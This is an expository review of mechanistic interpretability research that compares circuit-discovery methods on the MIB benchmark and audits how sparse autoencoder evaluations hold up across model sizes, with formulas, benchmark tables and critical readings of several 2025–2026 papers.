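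When a network's circuit is known, a method can be scored by AUROC on how well it separates the circuit's connections from the rest. Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on 16 networks. ACDC, which works backwards from the output and removes connections whose replacement has little effect, did best. A gradient method with several steps was statistically indistinguishable from it, while the simplest gradient method did poorly.

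Part of this ranking may come from the way Gupta and colleagues trained the networks. They found unusually small gradients, which could handicap gradient methods, and suspect that training to 100% on all three goals caused this. The ground-truth circuit also depends on the type of ablation. Setting activations to zero, instead of patching them, showed that some parts outside the circuit had effects. They warn that results on such small, single-task networks may not represent larger models.

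### How the methods score a connection

An edge connects the output of one part of a model to the input of a later part. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges between its heads and MLPs (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024, *Have Faith in Faithfulness*).

**Exact patching** measures each edge's effect by activation patching, which takes a separate run for every edge.

**Edge attribution patching** (EAP) estimates all these effects together from two forward runs and one backward run, which computes the gradients. For an edge from part u to part v, the score is

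score = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL,

where zᵤ is u's output on the original input, z′ᵤ its output on the altered one, and ∇ᵥL the gradient of the loss with respect to v's input. The estimate assumes that the loss changes along a straight line.

Suppose the model's performance equals min(z, 1), where z is a single activation that is 3 on the original input and 0 on the altered one. Patching lowers performance from 1 to 0, but the gradient at z = 3 is zero, so EAP estimates no effect.

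**EAP with integrated gradients** (EAP-IG) averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs, as the integrated gradients heatmap method does. In the example, the gradients at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3 average 0.2. Multiplying by the change in z, which is −3, gives −0.6, much closer to the true effect of −1. The "inputs" version blends the two inputs and runs the rest of the model on the blend. The "activations" version blends the activations of each layer separately, which multiplies the computation by the number of layers.

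**Learned masks** give every edge a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of its original value it keeps. Training adjusts all the numbers together to minimise

(difference from the full model's output) + λ × (sum of the mask values),

where λ sets how strongly training favours a small circuit. Edges with high final values form the circuit. This is the only one of the four approaches that takes into account how edges act in combination, but it needs a training run for each task.

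On six tasks with GPT-2 Small, Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's, and exact patching sometimes did better than both. They also found that a circuit can overlap heavily with a reference circuit and still be unfaithful. A high AUROC against a known circuit therefore doesn't guarantee faithfulness, because AUROC measures overlap.

### Models, tasks and scores in MIB

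The circuit track of MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, uses five models. The smallest is a network with a known circuit, which has six layers of four heads and was trained on the name task with Gupta and colleagues' method. The others are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Besides the name task, the language models are tested on two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions whose answer is in the prompt, and ARC, a set of school science questions split into easy and challenge parts. Only Llama is tested on all of them, because the benchmark skips tasks that a model does poorly on.

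The language models have no answer key, so Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness. They keep a circuit C, replace everything outside it with activations from an altered input, and compute

f(C) = ( m(C) − m(∅) ) / ( m(N) − m(∅) ),

where m is the logit difference between the two answers, N the full model and ∅ the model with every edge replaced. They do this for circuits with a share k of the edges, at ten sizes from 0.1% to 100%, and combine the results into two scores:

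- **CPR** (circuit performance ratio) = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk. Higher is better.
- **CMD** (circuit-model distance) = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk. Zero is best.

CPR and CMD can conflict. A circuit that omits heads that work against the right answer may favor that answer more strongly than the full model does. If f were 1.5 at every circuit size, CPR would be 1.5, which is excellent, but CMD would be 0.5, which is poor. CPR is better suited to finding the parts of a model that help with a task, and CMD to explaining everything the model does on it.

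Both scores give little weight to small circuits, because only a tenth of the range they integrate over covers circuits with less than 10% of the edges. A method whose circuits recovered nothing up to 1% of the edges and everything from 2% on would have a CMD of about 0.015, better than any method in the benchmark achieves on GPT-2 Small's public name-task test. Yet Hanna and colleagues aim for circuits with 1–2% of the edges.

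### The order of methods on each model

The name task is the only one that all five models share. The table gives AUROC for the known circuit (higher is better) and CMD for the language models (lower is better). The numbers in brackets rank the seven methods that ran on every model.

| Method | Known circuit | GPT-2 Small | Qwen 0.5B | Gemma 2B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.81 (1) | 0.03 (1=) | 0.01 (1) | 0.03 (1) | 0.01 (1=) |
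| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.71 (4=) | 0.03 (1=) | 0.02 (2) | 0.04 (2) | 0.01 (1=) |
| EAP | 0.73 (3) | 0.03 (1=) | 0.15 (3) | 0.06 (3) | 0.01 (1=) |
| EAP, average as replacement | 0.78 (2) | 0.29 (5) | 0.18 (4) | 0.25 (4) | 0.04 (4) |
| Neuron attribution with IG | 0.62 (6) | 0.27 (4) | 0.20 (5) | 0.26 (5) | 0.19 (5) |
| Neuron attribution | 0.30 (7) | 0.38 (6) | 0.33 (6) | 0.37 (6) | 0.29 (6) |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 (4=) | 0.42 (7) | 0.69 (7) | 0.75 (7) | 0.83 (7) |
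| Exact patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – |
| EAP, learned replacement | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 | – | – |
| Random circuit | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

Neuron attribution scores single neurons instead of edges. Information flow routes compare one part's output with the next part's input and involve no patching.

The ranking transfers very well among language models. The Spearman correlation between the rankings on GPT-2 Small and Llama is 0.96 (tied methods share their average rank), and the order on Qwen and Gemma is identical. Most of this agreement comes from large gaps between groups of methods. The three leading methods tie on both GPT-2 Small and Llama, so neither model helps choose among them on this task.

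The method rankings on the known-circuit network and Llama have a correlation of only 0.62. With seven methods, statistical significance at the 5% level requires about 0.79. The change of metric from AUROC to CMD is a more plausible cause of the disagreement than model size. Size is unlikely to be the main reason, since the known-circuit ranking agrees even less with the ranking on GPT-2 Small (0.47), the smallest of the language models. Information flow routes tie for fourth on the known circuit but come last on every language model, and on Gemma and Llama they do worse than random circuits.

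The winner on the known circuit, EAP-IG with activations, shares first place on Llama for the name task and arithmetic. It loses to plain EAP on Llama's three other tasks:

| Llama task (CMD) | EAP | EAP-IG, inputs | EAP-IG, activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| ARC, easy | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| ARC, challenge | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

The multiple-choice test has only 50 questions, and the activations version ties with EAP at 0.12 on a second, private set of 50. The evidence that it does worse on the challenge questions is much stronger, since the private scores there are 0.38 and 0.19. The extra gradient steps helped on the known circuit but made the circuits worse on the hardest task in the benchmark.

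How well rankings transfer also depends on the score. On multiple choice, the rankings for Qwen and Llama correlate at 0.86 by CMD but only 0.40 by CPR. Neuron attribution with integrated gradients has the highest CPR on Llama (1.87) but the second-worst CMD of the seven methods (0.33), presumably because its circuits give the right answer a far larger margin than the full model does. On the name task, the rankings for GPT-2 Small and Llama correlate at 0.71 by CPR, and EAP-IG with inputs ranks first of the seven methods on both models.

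Three methods have no scores on Gemma or Llama, including exact patching, which had the best CMD and CPR of all the methods on GPT-2 Small's name task. Exact patching and EAP with learned replacement values would have exceeded Mueller and colleagues' one-week limit. The learned mask needed more than the 80 gigabytes of memory on their graphics card, even with one example at a time.

Exact patching's results also undermine a claim by Gupta and colleagues, who describe their networks with known circuits as a worst-case test. They argue that a method that fails on these networks will not give faithful results on leading language models. Exact patching scored 0.28 on MIB's known circuit, well below guessing, but came first on GPT-2 Small. On Qwen, however, its CMD rose to 0.49. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they used too few examples because the method takes so long to run, so these erratic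 results may not show it at its best.

EAP and its variants require little enough compute to test directly on an 8B model, so transfer from smaller models matters less for them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) evaluates a proposed replacement for their gradient step this way, using MIB's Llama tests and three random seeds.

### Finding where a variable is stored

MIB's second track starts from a guess about what a model computes. For multiple choice, the guess is that the model first works out the position of the right answer and then looks up its letter, much like the account that Lieberum and colleagues tested in Chinchilla. A method has to find the features that hold the position. The test works like this:

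1. Take one question whose second option is right, and another whose fourth option is right and whose options have different letters.
2. Run the model on the other question and store its activations at one layer.
3. Run the first question, but replace only the features that supposedly hold the position.
4. Check whether the model now answers with the letter of the first question's fourth option.

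The score is the percentage of such swaps that have the predicted effect. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses labelled pairs of questions to train a set of directions in the activations until the swap works. The other methods start from features that already exist, namely single neurons, SAE features or principal components (the directions in which activations vary most), and train a mask to choose among them. The simplest baseline swaps all the activations. These are averages over layers:

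| Variable | Model | DAS | Neurons | SAE features | Principal components | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer position, multiple choice | Qwen 0.5B | 78 | 60 | – | 54 | 49 |
| | Gemma 2B | 77 | 63 | 51 | 52 | 44 |
| | Llama 8B | 77 | 66 | 58 | 53 | 46 |
| Answer position, ARC easy | Gemma 2B | 76 | 63 | 54 | 64 | 43 |
| | Llama 8B | 74 | 69 | 55 | 72 | 47 |
| Continent of a city | Gemma 2B | 75 | 66 | 64 | 63 | 48 |
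| | Llama 8B | 75 | 68 | 64 | 62 | 53 |
| Carried 1 in addition | Gemma 2B | 31 | 33 | 32 | 32 | 29 |
| | Llama 8B | 54 | 47 | 38 | 37 | 35 |

DAS leads on all three models, except on the carried 1 in Gemma. It also leads on GPT-2 Small, where the only test is on the name task and uses a different measure. Mueller and colleagues tested SAE features on eight variables in both Gemma and Llama, including four that are not in the table. DAS beat SAE features in 15 of the 16 comparisons, and single neurons beat them in all 16.

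DAS has an advantage over SAEs because it builds its directions for the variable being tested, while the SAEs come from general-purpose collections. Neurons have no such advantage, so their lead over SAE features is stronger evidence against SAEs. That lead is often small, though, and SAE features sometimes score slightly higher than neurons in the best single layer.

Gemma and Llama differ greatly on only one variable, the carried 1. Size is a poor explanation for this difference, since Llama treats a two-digit number as one token while Gemma splits it into digits. Llama's score also calls for caution, because in some test pairs the carried 1 always changes together with the tens digit of the answer, so a method can succeed by finding that digit. The methods failed completely on randomly chosen sums, where this shortcut doesn't work.

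### The 2025 shared task

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing language models, ran a competition based on MIB. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report entries from three teams for circuits and one team for variables. They describe notable gains, but most entries cover only some of the models. Their tables compare the entries' private-test scores with baseline scores that match MIB's public test, so the comparisons below use private-test baselines unless they concern the public test.

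Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, still scored edges with EAP-IG but changed how edges are selected for the circuit. They recomputed the scores on ten resampled datasets and dropped edges whose sign was unstable, reserved part of the circuit for edges with positive scores, and used an optimiser to choose the set of edges with the highest total score. On the public test, their chosen combinations of these changes beat the usual selection in all six comparisons on GPT-2 Small and Qwen, but did worse in four of six on Gemma. Most differences were small, such as 0.0294 against 0.0308. Nikankin and colleagues note that the optimiser scales poorly to larger models.

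Arad and colleagues also list Llama scores for this team. Compared with the unmodified method, CPR improved on all three tasks, for example from 2.04 to 2.39 on the name task. But CMD on multiple choice got much worse, rising from 0.14 to 0.45.

Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, averaged the scores of EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and a learned mask that started from EAP-IG's scores. On the name task, CPR rose from 1.89 to 2.43 on GPT-2 Small and from 1.73 to 1.88 on Qwen, while average CMD stayed at 0.03. Their gain on multiple-choice questions with Qwen is uncertain because they report a baseline of 1.15, just below their 1.19, but Mueller and colleagues report 1.61 for the same baseline. Mondorf and colleagues did not test Gemma or Llama, and they leave efficiency on larger models to future work.

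The third team's method scores whole paths from input to output instead of single edges. Its CMD on the name task was 0.02 on GPT-2 Small but 0.57 on Qwen, not far from the 0.72 of a random circuit. Exact patching also did far worse on Qwen, so a near-perfect score on GPT-2 Small is weak evidence of how well a method will work on a model only four times as large.

The only team in the variable track added non-linear steps to the training of DAS. On Llama, the simpler of the team's two versions raised the score from 75 to 84 for a city's continent, from 58 to 70 for its country and from 63 to 72 for its language. It did not improve the scores for the carried 1 in Llama (53 against 54) or the answer position in Qwen (78 for both), and the team submitted nothing for Gemma. Arad and colleagues add that a sufficiently flexible method can compute a variable itself instead of finding it in the model,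 so the higher scores still need controls.

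## Sparse autoencoder evaluations across model sizes

SAE features did worse than single neurons at locating variables in the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, but researchers also test SAEs in other ways, such as how well someone can describe a feature or how well it steers a model. Results are harder to compare across model sizes for SAEs than for most methods, because the SAEs also vary in size.

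### How an SAE is trained

An SAE takes a list of activations x, usually from one layer at one token's position, and rewrites it as a much longer list of features z, most of them zero. An encoder computes the features, and a decoder turns them back into activations:

z = ReLU( W_enc · x + b_enc )

x̂ = W_dec · z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is a direction in the model's activation space, and the value of a feature sets how much of its direction the decoder adds. Training adjusts the SAE's weights to minimise

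loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ |zⱼ|.

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises active features, with λ setting the balance. The language model itself stays fixed.

Many newer designs limit the number of active features directly. TopK keeps the k most active features for each token, while BatchTopK keeps an average of k per token across a batch. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature. Matryoshka SAEs nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones and train each to reconstruct the activations on its own.

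The loss doesn't reward features for being understandable or for matching what the model uses. Researchers hope that sparsity leads to such features, but they need separate tests to check whether it does.

### Model size and dictionary size

The dictionary size is the number of features in z. Papers often give it as a multiple of the number of activations in x, called the expansion ratio. A dictionary of 32,768 features has a ratio of 16 on Qwen3-1.7B, which has 2,048 activations per position, but 8 on Qwen3-8B, which has 4,096. Anyone comparing SAEs on these two models can keep the dictionary size or the ratio constant, but not both.

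In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) varied dictionary size and model size separately. Their main measure was explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. On Llama-3.1-8B, increasing the dictionary from 16,000 to 128,000 features raised explained variance from 0.653 to 0.720. With the dictionary fixed at 32,000 features, it was 0.796 on Qwen3-1.7B but 0.743 on Qwen3-8B. Explained variance rose with dictionary size and fell with model size, so it could rise, fall or stay the same in a study that increases both.

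One pattern held across model sizes. Koriagin and colleagues trained SAEs by replaying a limited store of activations many times. Explained variance rose quickly as the store grew and then levelled off on Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B, as it did on Llama. With the longest training on Llama, the store needed to reach this plateau roughly doubled each time the dictionary doubled, from 20–40 million activations for 16,000 features to 160–320 million for 128,000. A store large enough for a small dictionary can therefore leave a large one undertrained.

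Anthropic researchers trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer in 2023 and on Claude 3 Sonnet, a far larger commercial model, in 2024. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) write in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* that early evaluations, including those two, relied mainly on reconstruction error and the interpretability of individual features. The 2024 work also searched existing text for passages that should activate a feature. SAEBench, the standard set of tests, did not appear until 2025. The Claude 3 Sonnet work is therefore evidence that SAEs can find interpretable features in a large model, but not that rankings of SAE designs transfer from small models to large ones.

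### What SAEBench measures

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues released SAEBench with a collection of SAEs for comparison. As Tian and colleagues describe it, the collection covers seven designs on two models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. Researchers can run most of the tests on other models too. Besides reconstruction, the main measures of quality are:

- **Sparse probing** finds the k features that best separate two kinds of text, such as French and other languages, and trains a classifier on those features alone. The original version uses five datasets, and a later one, sae-probes, uses 113.
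- **Automated interpretability** has one language model describe a feature from examples and another use the description to predict which new texts activate it.
- **RAVEL** tries to change one fact about an entity, such as a city's country, without changing others, such as its language. Its datasets in SAEBench work only with Gemma-2-2B.
- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** trains a classifier on biased data, for example texts in which all the doctors are men. It then switches off the features most associated with gender and measures how much of the accuracy lost to the bias returns.
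- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** switches off the features that matter most to one classifier, such as a detector of one profession, and measures how much more this harms it than the detectors of other professions.

### An audit of the measures

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked these measures in three ways. The first was to run each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. Any spread in the scores is then noise from the test itself. The table shows means and standard deviations for four SAEs, with the dictionary size under each model's name:

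| Test | GPT-2 Small (32k) | Gemma-2 2B (16k) | Gemma-2 2B (65k) | Llama-3.1 8B (32k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 feature | 0.690 ± 0.001 | 0.763 ± 0.001 | 0.763 ± 0.001 | 0.742 ± 0.003 |
| Sparse probing, 1 feature | 0.700 ± 0.006 | 0.756 ± 0.004 | 0.722 ± 0.009 | 0.782 ± 0.003 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.868 ± 0.003 | 0.820 ± 0.003 | 0.839 ± 0.004 | 0.860 ± 0.004 |
| SCR, 10 features removed | 0.128 ± 0.005 | 0.287 ± 0.009 | 0.174 ± 0.008 | 0.121 ± 0.006 |
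| TPP, 500 features removed | 0.337 ± 0.009 | 0.400 ± 0.006 | 0.345 ± 0.010 | 0.127 ± 0.004 |

The noise in the first three tests is small on every model, about 1% of the score or less. The scores show no common trend with model size. From Gemma to Llama, the sparse probing score rises and the sae-probes score falls, even though the two tests differ mainly in their datasets and in how they fit the classifier. Both changes are well beyond the noise, but neither is evidence about size because the SAEs come from different developers and layers. SCR scores differ more between the two dictionaries on Gemma than between GPT-2 Small and Llama.

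From the standard deviation s, Chanin derives the smallest difference that is reliable at the 95% level when two SAEs each get a single run:

smallest reliable difference ≈ 3.93 · s

On the 65k Gemma SAE, this is 0.004 for sae-probes with one feature, 0.035 for ordinary sparse probing with one feature, and 0.083 for TPP with 50 features removed. The average score in that TPP setting is only 0.094, so one SAE could score almost twice as high as another by chance.

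For the second check, he trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. He ranked the SAEs by how closely their directions matched the true ones, then compared that ranking with the ranking from each test. Sparse probing did reasonably well on tasks involving features the SAEs could be expected to learn, with rank correlations of 0.48 to 0.87. TPP's correlation was −0.03 in its standard setting, with 10 features removed. SCR's was 0.65 in the same setting but −0.64 with 500 removed. Even in its standard setting, SCR ranked 11 of the 35 SAEs above a perfect one made from the true features.

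The third check tracked four SAEs on Gemma-2-2B through training. A useful score should generally improve as training goes on, but TPP fell for all four when the test removed 50 or more features, and SCR fell for two of them even in its standard setting. Chanin recommends against using either score.

He found sae-probes to be the most reliable of the quality tests, but it too has trouble telling similar SAEs apart. He trained four Matryoshka variants that differed in one setting, with three random seeds for each. Only seven of 34 scores separated the variants better than chance: four measures of reconstruction, sae-probes with one or five features, and one RAVEL score. Even on these, the variants differed only slightly. On several other scores, including ordinary sparse probing with one feature, a different variant scored best with each seed.

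The tests also ranked these variants inconsistently. The average rank correlation between tests was 0.08, compared with 0.44 for four SAEs that differed more. These checks used a single language model, so the tests may separate SAEs better or worse on models of other sizes.

### When a reversal is evidence of anything

Many published differences between SAE designs are small, so some apparent reversals in their ranking between a small model and a large one are probably due to chance. A reversal is convincing only if one design leads on the small model and the other leads on the large model, both by more than the noise.

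Training an SAE again can change which one scores best, so repeating the test on a single trained SAE isn't enough to measure the noise in a comparison. The settings also need to match across model sizes. In the Matryoshka comparison, sparse probing with one feature and with ten gave rankings that correlated at −0.4, so a study that used one feature on the small model and ten on the large one could find a reversed ranking even if model size had no effect.

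### Cosine-scored SAEs

Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, report a gain in sparse probing that is far larger than this noise, but that appears to vanish in some other models. Their method changes how the encoder scores a feature. A standard encoder uses the inner product of the activations x and the feature's encoder weights w:

w · x = ‖w‖ · ‖x‖ · cos(x, w)

The score depends on both how well the activations line up with the feature and their overall length ‖x‖. If w has length 1, a token whose activations have length 10 and a cosine of 0.3 with w scores 3, while a much better aligned token with length 2 and a cosine of 0.9 scores only 1.8. BatchTopK keeps the highest scores across a batch of tokens, so it favors the first token. Yet many language models use RMSNorm, which rescales activations to a standard length before each part of the model processes them, so the original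 length has little effect on what those parts compute.

The new score has an adjustable exponent a:

score = eᵇ · ‖x‖ᵃ · cos(x, w) + constant

When a = 1, this is the standard score apart from a scale factor, and when a = 0, length has no effect. Training on the middle layer of Qwen3-8B gave an a of about 0.26. With that value, and with b and the constant at zero, the two tokens in the example score about 0.55 and 1.08, so the better match scores higher.

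On that layer, accuracy with the single best feature rose from 0.667 to 0.813, averaged over three training seeds, when each feature had its own exponent. Reconstruction was equally good. But the standard SAE was 3.5 points better at detecting sentiment, and a language model could predict the activations of 20.1% of its features from a short description, compared with 19.2% of the new ones.

To separate model size from dictionary size, Naihin and Stambler trained both kinds of SAE on three Qwen3 models at three expansion ratios, again with three seeds each. The table gives the gain from cosine scoring in percentage points, with the dictionary size in brackets:

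| Model | Ratio 4 | Ratio 8 | Ratio 16 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.1 (8,192) | 5.0 (16,384) | 4.7 (32,768) | 5.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 11.2 (10,240) | 12.5 (20,480) | 11.4 (40,960) | 11.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.9 (16,384) | 9.0 (32,768) | 7.6 (65,536) | 9.2 |

The winner is the same in all nine cells. With dictionaries of equal size, the gain is about twice as large on the 8B model as on the 1.7B model, at 10.9 against 5.0 points with 16,384 features and 9.0 against 4.7 with 32,768. This is unusually direct evidence that model size affects the gain. The dip from 4B to 8B is less certain, since the standard deviations of single cells reach 2.6 points.

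The trend may not hold outside Qwen3. On Gemma-2-2B the gain is only 3.4 points, which Naihin and Stambler attribute to the model's small number of activations per position. But Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 per position, more than Qwen3-1.7B, where the gain is larger, so something else about the model must matter as well.

Absolute scores are also hard to compare, even within the paper. Two of its tables list what appears to be the same standard SAE on Qwen3-8B, with the same layer, dictionary size, amount of training and sparsity. Its score is 0.530 in one table and 0.731 in the other, a difference much too large to be test noise. Cosine scoring does better in both tables, by 11.8 and 8.5 points, so the direction of the effect seems more reliable than its size.

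The apparent reversal concerns deep layers of Pythia-2.8B, Pythia-6.9B and Falcon-7B, where Naihin and Stambler state that the advantage in probing no longer holds. The figures they give come from a different test. They removed a feature's direction from the activations of many tokens and measured how much the model's predictions changed, then checked whether the cosine or the inner product correlated better with that change. These are the shares of features for which the cosine did better:

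| Model | Shallow layers | Deep layers |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | about 100% | 40% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 83–90% | 50–70% |
| Falcon-7B | 90–100% | 40–47% |
| Qwen3-8B | about 44% | about 78% |

This test is a poor substitute for probing scores. In the shallow Qwen3-8B layer, the inner product did better for most features, but a cosine-scored SAE still scored 0.786 in sparse probing after training on 50 million tokens, while a standard SAE scored 0.613 after 500 million. A rate of 40% in a deep Pythia layer is therefore weak evidence that the probing advantage has disappeared.

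If the reversal is real, size is unlikely to be the cause, because the three models fall within the size range of the Qwen3 models. Unlike the Qwen3 models, they use LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the activations before rescaling them. Naihin and Stambler suggest that subtracting the mean preserves some information about length, but they did not test this. Their suggestion needs more explanation, because doubling every activation leaves the output of LayerNorm unchanged, as it does with RMSNorm. Naihin and Stambler leave models above 8B to future work.

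### Wider dictionaries and less sensitive features

A description such as "harmful requests" may fit every text that activates a feature, yet the feature may stay inactive on many other harmful requests. Tian and colleagues call the missing property sensitivity and measure it in four steps:

1. Collect 15 short texts that activate the feature.
2. Ask a language model to write ten new texts like them, without giving it a description of the feature.
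3. Run the new texts through the model and the SAE.
4. Count the share that activates the feature.

A low score could also mean that the new texts were bad imitations. To test this, people compared texts that had failed to activate a feature with real examples, without knowing which was which. They rated 79% of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the feature's other examples, close to the 83% for texts that did activate it.

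On Gemma-2-2B, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. The study's filters removed 51% of features from the smaller SAEs and 79% from the larger ones, excluding those that were rare or needed a longer context. The comparison therefore covers only the easier features, and the decline might be larger without the filters.

All seven SAEBench designs showed the same decline with larger dictionaries on both Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, which come from different families and differ more than tenfold in size. Even Matryoshka SAEs declined, although they were designed to avoid problems that come with larger dictionaries. Differences between the designs were mostly too noisy to rank them, but among the widest SAEs, the older ReLU design came last on Gemma and was among the worst on Pythia.

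Wider dictionaries also tend to reconstruct activations better and score higher on automated interpretability, the usual measures, even though their features miss more of the relevant texts. Someone who widens the dictionary along with the model may therefore see sensitivity fall and wrongly attribute the drop to the larger model.

### ScopeSAE from 0.5B to 8B

Most SAEs read one fixed layer. Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, instead choose a layer for each token. If J is the log-probability of the next token and h the activations at a layer, the layer's score is

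score = h · ∇ₕJ,

a gradient estimate of how much J would fall if h were zero. They standardise the scores across layers, pick the highest and train one SAE on the activations chosen this way.

They then put the SAE's reconstruction back into the model and measure the change in cross-entropy, the average of −log p for the correct next token. Reconstruction loses information, so one expects predictions to get worse. On Llama-3.2-1B they did get worse with a TopK SAE (+0.10), but with ScopeSAE they improved (−0.20). The improvement recurred on three other models:

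| Model | Dictionary size | Change in cross-entropy | Features counted as interpretable | Share of dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 7,168 | −1.15 | 433 | 6% |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 16,384 | −0.20 | 5,319 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28,672 | −0.29 | 13,229 | 46% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 32,768 | −0.12 | 14,022 | 43% |

Zeng and colleagues take the growing number of interpretable features as a sign that larger models contain more structure. The dictionary also grows with the model, but this can't explain the whole increase, because the share of features counted as interpretable rises too. "Interpretable" here only means that a feature's activation passes a fixed threshold in at least four contexts, and the threshold may be easier to reach in some models than in others.

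These results show that ScopeSAE's effects recur across models. Zeng and colleagues compared it with five rival methods only on the 1B model, so they did not test whether its lead over other SAEs also recurs.

Better predictions are also a doubtful sign of a good explanation, since a faithful reconstruction should also reproduce the model's mistakes. On the 1B model, ScopeSAE changed the full set of output probabilities more than four times as much as the TopK SAE did, measured by KL divergence. It improved predictions where the model was already right and worsened them where the model was wrong, which looks more like added confidence than a more faithful reconstruction.

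The figure for Qwen2.5 0.5B needs particular caution. A fall of 1.15 means the typical probability of the correct token more than triples. The layer choice uses the correct next token, so it could leak information about the answer. Zeng and colleagues ruled this out on the 1B model by choosing layers with the model's own predicted token, which gave almost the same improvement (−0.21). The same check is needed on the 0.5B model because its improvement is nearly six times as large.

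### SAEs with frozen random parts

If the usual tests detect meaningful features, an SAE that cannot learn its features properly should fail them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues built three such SAEs as baselines in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). The first fixes the decoder's directions at random values and trains everything else. The second fixes the encoder's weights and trains only the thresholds and the decoder. The third, called "soft-frozen", lets the decoder's directions move but keeps their cosine similarity to their random starting points at 0.8 or higher.

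Most of the experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on layer 19 of the same model and on layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, with an expansion ratio of 32 throughout. These are their headline scores:

| Measure | Baseline | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing | 0.69 | 0.72 |
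| Causal editing (RAVEL) | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Because the gaps are small, a high score on these tests is weak evidence that training found the model's real features. SAEs could still learn a great deal, even under the soft-frozen baseline's constraint. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that point, because √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02.

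Chanin also tested an SAE with random weights on Gemma-2-2B and found a much clearer gap, with a score of 0.745 on sae-probes compared with 0.881 for the trained SAE. A clearer gap is expected because he randomised the whole SAE and adjusted only its threshold, while the frozen baselines train everything except one part. When he shuffled the decoder's directions among the features of a trained SAE, scores on sparse probing, sae-probes and automated interpretability barely changed, because these tests use only the encoder. Good scores on the three tests are therefore not evidence that a feature's direction is right, on a model of any size.

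Korznikov and colleagues ran a more direct test on artificial data, mixing 3,200 known features into 100 dimensions, with some features much more common than others. Four SAE designs all reached an explained variance of 0.71, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%. On Llama-3.1-8B, Koriagin and colleagues found almost equal explained variance for TopK (0.681) and BatchTopK (0.680). Given the result on artificial data, one of them could still find many more of the real features than the other.

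### Steering and simpler methods

Comparisons with simpler methods avoid some of these problems because they test whether an SAE is useful for a task. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of steering a model, which here means making its answers include a chosen concept. Steering with an SAE feature involves adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activations as it generates text. Two simpler methods are asking for the concept in the prompt and adding the difference between average activations on texts with and without the concept. According to Chanin's summary of the results, SAEs did worse than both.

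Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, used the AxBench score to compare SAEs with one another on models of three sizes. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it includes the concept (C), follows the instruction (I) and reads fluently (F). The score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / ( 1/C + 1/I + 1/F )

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. This prevents an SAE from scoring well by forcing a concept into nonsensical text.

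The researchers trained 30 SAEs on each model, combining five designs with six levels of sparsity, all with about 16,000 features. For each model, they then compared the SAEs' ranking by automated interpretability with their ranking by steering. The Kendall correlation was 0.22 on Gemma-2-2B, 0.46 on Qwen-2.5-3B and 0.31 on Gemma-2-9B. Two unrelated rankings of 30 SAEs would have a correlation above about 0.25 or below about -0.25 one time in twenty, so the Gemma-2-2B result could be chance. The correlations for the two Gemma models are too close to suggest an effect of size, and the highest correlation was on Qwen-2.5-3B, which is between them in size.

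Sparsity made a larger difference. Across the three models, the correlation was 0.54 for SAEs with about 50 active features per token and −0.22 for those with about 520. Choosing an SAE for steering by its interpretability score may therefore work well among sparse SAEs but badly among dense ones, in any of these models.

Steering scores also depend on which features researchers choose. Wang and colleagues selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its next token, which raised steering scores by an average of 52.5% over the best earlier selection method. Among these features, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to about zero. Some of the SAEs' disadvantage in AxBench may therefore come from how researchers pick features, but improving on another selection method doesn't show that SAEs now match prompting.

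## Probes for lying and test awareness from 0.3B to a trillion parameters

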